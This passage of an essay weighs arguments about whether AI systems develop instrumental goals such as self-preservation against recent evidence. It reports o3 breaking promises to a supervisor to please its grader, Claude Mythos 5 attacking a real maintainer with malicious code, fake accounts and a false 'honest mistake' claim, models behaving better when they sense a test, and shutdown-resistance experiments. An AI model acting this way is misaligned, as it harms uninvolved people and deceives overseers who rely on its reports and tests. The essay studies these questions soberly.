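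Hendrycks could answer that competition will push companies into selecting dangerous systems. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where companies compete hard and flying has become much safer, because passengers and regulators punish airlines that crash. They admit that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has so many uses and engineers don't understand its inner workings. But breeders produced tame dogs without knowing anything about genes. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, selection could make them selfish and they might resist being switched off. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel makes a similar exception in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015). He says that computers don't mind being switched off, but that machines which had to compete for electricity to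 survive, and could change their behaviour, might become self-interested.

This is a convincing answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't answer Omohundro or Bostrom. Boudry and Friederich describe instrumental convergence as a separate argument for expecting self-preservation without natural selection, and they put it outside the scope of their paper.

The omission matters when Boudry and Friederich discuss deception. A clever system might work out what its breeders are selecting for and pretend to be tame. They reply that only an already selfish system would do this, so the objection risks assuming what it is trying to prove. This reply works against an argument from natural selection but not against Bostrom's, because the parcel agent isn't selfish. If it expects its owner to retrain it to collect litter after discovering its plans for the switch, its parcel goal alone gives it a reason to hide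 them.

### Does the danger stay with the user?

Boudry writes that today's AI systems will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. Slingerland would agree, and would add that we should worry about the people doing the asking. But people constantly ask AI systems for things, and how far their intentions determine what happens next depends on how much they leave to the system.

Slingerland compares AI to a screwdriver and a nuclear bomb, neither of which makes choices for its user. The user of a screwdriver chooses the screw, the direction and when to stop, so anyone who knows what the user is doing knows what the screwdriver will do. A nuclear bomb is a better comparison for how much damage AI might cause, but its user still chooses the target and the moment, and the bomb can't try another plan if the first one fails. An agent is useful because it can look for another way to reach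 the goal its user chose. The user leaves at least some of the steps to the machine, and Omohundro and Bostrom worry about how the machine will choose them.

Stuart Russell, in a reply to Brooks and others that MIRI quotes, explains how this goes wrong without any ill will. A system's objective usually depends on only some of the things it can affect, and a system that optimises the objective will often push the others to extremes. Suppose the parcel agent's score counts only parcels, its owner never thought about lawns, and driving across one saves a second. The agent will drive across every lawn on the route, because the time saved lets it deliver more parcels and damaging the grass doesn't lower its score.

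Slingerland tells us to fear the "creators" of tools as well as their "wielders", so he could reasonably blame the lawns on whoever wrote the score. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million, and it would be silly to blame the software. But if fearing the creators includes fearing their honest mistakes, we won't find the danger by looking for people with bad motives. Blaming the creators also gives us little reason to be calm about AI, since every industrial accident is somebody's fault in this sense.

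Pinker calls these stories about supplied goals "self-refuting" because they assume engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine yet foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also assume a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its owner meant. He argues that interpreting what people mean and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so no engineer could forget to install them.

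Pinker's point about the machine is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's machine may understand that its owner likes the neighbours' lawns without that affecting its choices. Pinker himself insists that intelligence doesn't supply goals. His point about the engineers is stronger. Rates of death in industry, transport and the home have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks, largely because people studied accidents and changed designs and rules. The same could happen with AI, provided that tests reveal how a system will behave in use and that people can still correct it after an accident, which would be harder if the system had a reason to resist correction.

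The best reply from people who see AI as a tool is that nobody has to build machines with so much freedom. Drexler proposes one way to give them less. Some AI systems would draw up alternative plans, others would help people evaluate them, and people would choose. Further systems would then carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources, while others monitored the results. Drexler wouldn't limit how intelligent any of these systems are, and he says the arrangement reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it.

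The parcel calculation suggests that this could work, since a short enough job removes the reason to disable the switch, and an agent that can't spend money can't get a second van. The plans are a harder case, because a person who approves a 300-page plan may not notice a step on page 212 that makes the off switch useless. A planning system whose only goal is to write the plan has no reason to hide such a step, but it might still include it because plans with that step score better.

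Limits also slow AI systems down. If a job takes 200 steps and a person needs a minute to approve each one, the approvals alone take more than three hours. A rival who skips them will finish first. Hendrycks predicts that companies and governments will hand over more and more decisions to AI for this reason. Boudry and Friederich reject his argument about selfishness, but they also expect strong incentives to build systems that understand their own situation, because such systems will be more powerful. Slingerland might point out that people would still be choosing to give up control, but many would do so because their competitors had.

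Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* that pessimists bear the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he has to show only that some capable designs stay under control. That is the right standard for somebody who claims that disaster is inevitable, but Omohundro claimed less. He expected drives only where nobody counteracts them. His worry is justified if some of the systems people actually build have lasting goals and the freedom to pursue them, even if many safer designs were available.

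## What tests of trained AI agents show

Slingerland's view that machines do what their programmers intended fits a program with hand-written rules better than it fits a language model. Engineers write the model's training procedure, but training sets billions of numbers that no person chose individually. Researchers can now test whether the resulting model has goals and where any such goals came from.

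### What each stage of training adds

Companies train a language model in stages. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, lists them as pretraining, midtraining, supervised fine-tuning and then heavy reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Accurate prediction is the training objective, but the trained model does nothing to make its predictions come true. It will complete half a soup recipe or half a ransom note. A pretrained model is about as close as anyone has come to building Slingerland's directionless intelligence, although, as Drexler points out, the text also carries the motives of the people who wrote it. Midtraining continues the process on more carefully chosen material.

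Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of requests paired with good answers, until it treats a request as a task to complete. Its goals at this stage are plainly supplied goals, since each one arrives with a prompt and lasts only until the conversation ends.

Over many tasks, reinforcement learning can give a model a general tendency, not found in any prompt, to complete tasks as graders measure completion. The model tries a task, a grader (often a program) scores the attempt, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time. If the task is to repair software and the grader runs a set of checks, training favours whatever passes the checks, which is usually a repair but could be a trick.

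A company can then turn the model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser, and letting it act repeatedly, using the result of each action to choose the next, sometimes for hours. When the record of its work gets too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that. Unlike a chess program, such an agent chooses among a vast range of actions, and it can have a fair amount of information about its own situation.

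### Whether models pursue the goals they get

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) separate these causes by assessing how fully a model uses its capabilities in a larger task that needs several of them. For example, a model might be able to judge a block's height accurately by measuring it ten times. If it measures each block only once when asked to build the tallest possible tower, it isn't fully using that ability. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

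Those models date from early 2025, which is old for this field. A successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), describes tests in which researchers altered an agent's surroundings in controlled ways. The agent's pursuit of its goal held up when the changes left the task equally hard and when the task included an instrumental goal. It did less well as tasks got harder, and things that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task could affect its behavior.

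This counts against the claim that AI has no goals at all, at least in the weak sense of "goal" that Omohundro and Bostrom need, because the agent kept heading for the same outcome when its circumstances changed. It also gives Boudry some support, since irrelevant cues could distract the agent, unlike the single-minded parcel agent. However, the researchers had built the instrumental goals into the tasks, so the result shows that an agent can pursue such a goal but doesn't show that it will develop an unwelcome one itself.

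### A goal that nobody chose

Slingerland says that people build the "wants" into machines. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a want that nobody had asked for, the want to satisfy the grader. It is hard to detect because a grader normally rewards what the developers want, so a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves the same way as one that aims at the task.

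The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether a model follows its developers or its grader by changing what it believed about each. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, so that one believed its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other believed the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its developers should break the promise more often when it believes the leadership wants the task finished, while one that follows the grader should break it more often when it believes the grader rewards finishing.

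They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The same thing happened, less evenly, across 14 coding evaluations in which the authorities disagreed only about style, such as whether to use double quotes. The model sided with the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between users and developers changed comparatively little.

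OpenAI presumably didn't set out to build a model that breaks promises to get a higher score from a scoring program. It supplied the scores, and training on them produced a tendency to do what the program rewards. Slingerland could still call this a supplied goal, since people ran the training, but then "supplied" would cover everything people cause, including what they would have wanted to avoid.

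*Physics of RL*, a post that works through a toy mathematical model, suggests why this might happen. If an AI trains on 100 kinds of task, training reinforces a habit that helps with only one kind when that kind comes up, but it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader wants on all 100. In the toy model, this reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. Real training is far messier, so this is a hypothesis, but it describes how a goal could arise without biological evolution and without anyone choosing it.

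The o3 result supports only cautious conclusions. The model is old, and these versions had none of the safety training that companies add before release. Højmark and colleagues also say that their method can't distinguish a model that treats the grader's approval as its final goal from one that seeks approval as a means, for instance to avoid modification. Only the second kind of model would be protecting its goals as Bostrom predicts. However, a leading prompt is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers taught the beliefs through training. They did so partly because a capable model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may suspect a test.

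### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* records that it ran the exercise 122 times, and that in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Most of these cases involved Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

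The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. Mythos 5 therefore didn't break out of any containment, and it was tested under more permissive conditions than ordinary users get.

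A news report, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), describes the worst run in detail. Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that the target network obtained software from the public code site GitHub, searched for related projects, and chose one whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a change containing malicious code and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When an outside developer spotted the malicious code, Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake, pretended to correct it, and tried to put the code back. The maintainer never approved the change, and the attack stopped only when the model had used up its allowance of text. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

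### The assigned task, survival, or neither

Slingerland asked what an AI system would do with the world if it took it over. Mythos 5 had a specific use for a stranger's software project, as a way into the network where the flag was. Nobody told it to deceive a maintainer, and it had no ancestors that had benefited from deception. This is a good example of a supplied goal leading to an instrumental goal that the people who set the task would have forbidden.

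The incident is poor evidence for a drive to survive. The actions in the published accounts were part of the hunt for the flag. In the institute's full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) write that the model's "motivations" were probably about completing assigned tasks, though they add that this is difficult to analyse. The incident also doesn't show that agents with very different final goals would turn to the same means, because hacking was the assigned job and tricking people is an ordinary part of hacking. An agent that set up fake accounts to pressure a stranger while booking somebody's holiday would be much better evidence for Bostrom's argument.

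Mythos 5 may have taken the maintainer for a character in the exercise, which would have made the attack a reasonable move in a game. It referred to the people it attacked as "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. They took the summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some replays they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer.

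After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Most of the other models in the comparison also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depended somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all Claude models, showed a clear gap.

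An innocent misunderstanding therefore explains only a little of what Mythos 5 did. Its reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were also bad. It often cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though real programmers' projects often contain one. Sometimes it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was fake, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported carrying on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect and that they rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not accurately reflect why it acts.

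The replays make it difficult to describe Mythos 5 as a single coherent agent. If we assume it believed the maintainer was real, we can predict its answers but not its actions. We can predict its actions quite well, through one obstacle after another, by assuming it wanted to get the flag. By Dennett's standard it had that goal, even if there is no good answer to what it believed. Boudry is right to doubt that such a system has a unified self with stable beliefs.

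The testers' instructions may explain part of the behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that some of the exercises mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. In seven of the 10 runs with these faulty instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network. An agent with an impossible task can only break a rule or give up, and training that rewards finished tasks seldom rewards giving up. Still, better instructions might not have protected the maintainer, since the 16 additions made little difference.

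The original incident involved a real maintainer and the real internet, so the common complaint that experiments on AI agents use artificial scenarios applies only to the replays. The better objection is that the circumstances were unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In all four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Role-play is therefore a more plausible explanation there than in the replays. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from evaluations and training, and found no other case as serious. That suggests such behaviour was rare in the places Anthropic looked, though a rare event can still happen often when people run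 millions of agents.

Experiments in which models acted to prevent people from shutting them down give more direct evidence about self-preservation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues mention some of these experiments in a later report. The usual reply is that conflicting instructions explain much of the effect, because a model told both to finish a job and to allow a shutdown can't always do both.

### Why newer models attacked less

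Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether the incident was a fluke. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each starting with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and repeated the exercises several times for most models. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and looked at the reasons models gave when they held back.

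| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
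| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might go ahead, and the rate for OpenAI's models did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. This is roughly what Omohundro would expect, since an agent that is better at finding ways to reach its goal has more ways worth trying. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs the model wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It was correct, so it may have acted differently than it would on the real internet.

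Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as people intend) in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often.

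If training explains the improvement, developers can substantially reduce this kind of behaviour from one model to the next. That would fit both Drexler's view and Omohundro's, since both allow that designers can counteract such tendencies. If the models were recognising tests, the low rates are much weaker evidence of how they will behave at work. The o3 experiment makes this a serious possibility, because a model that follows its grader would tend to behave well whenever it detects signs of grading. Pinker's comparison with industrial safety would then be less reassuring, because the models, unlike a boiler, might behave differently when inspected.

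UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. But it warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have known they were being tested.
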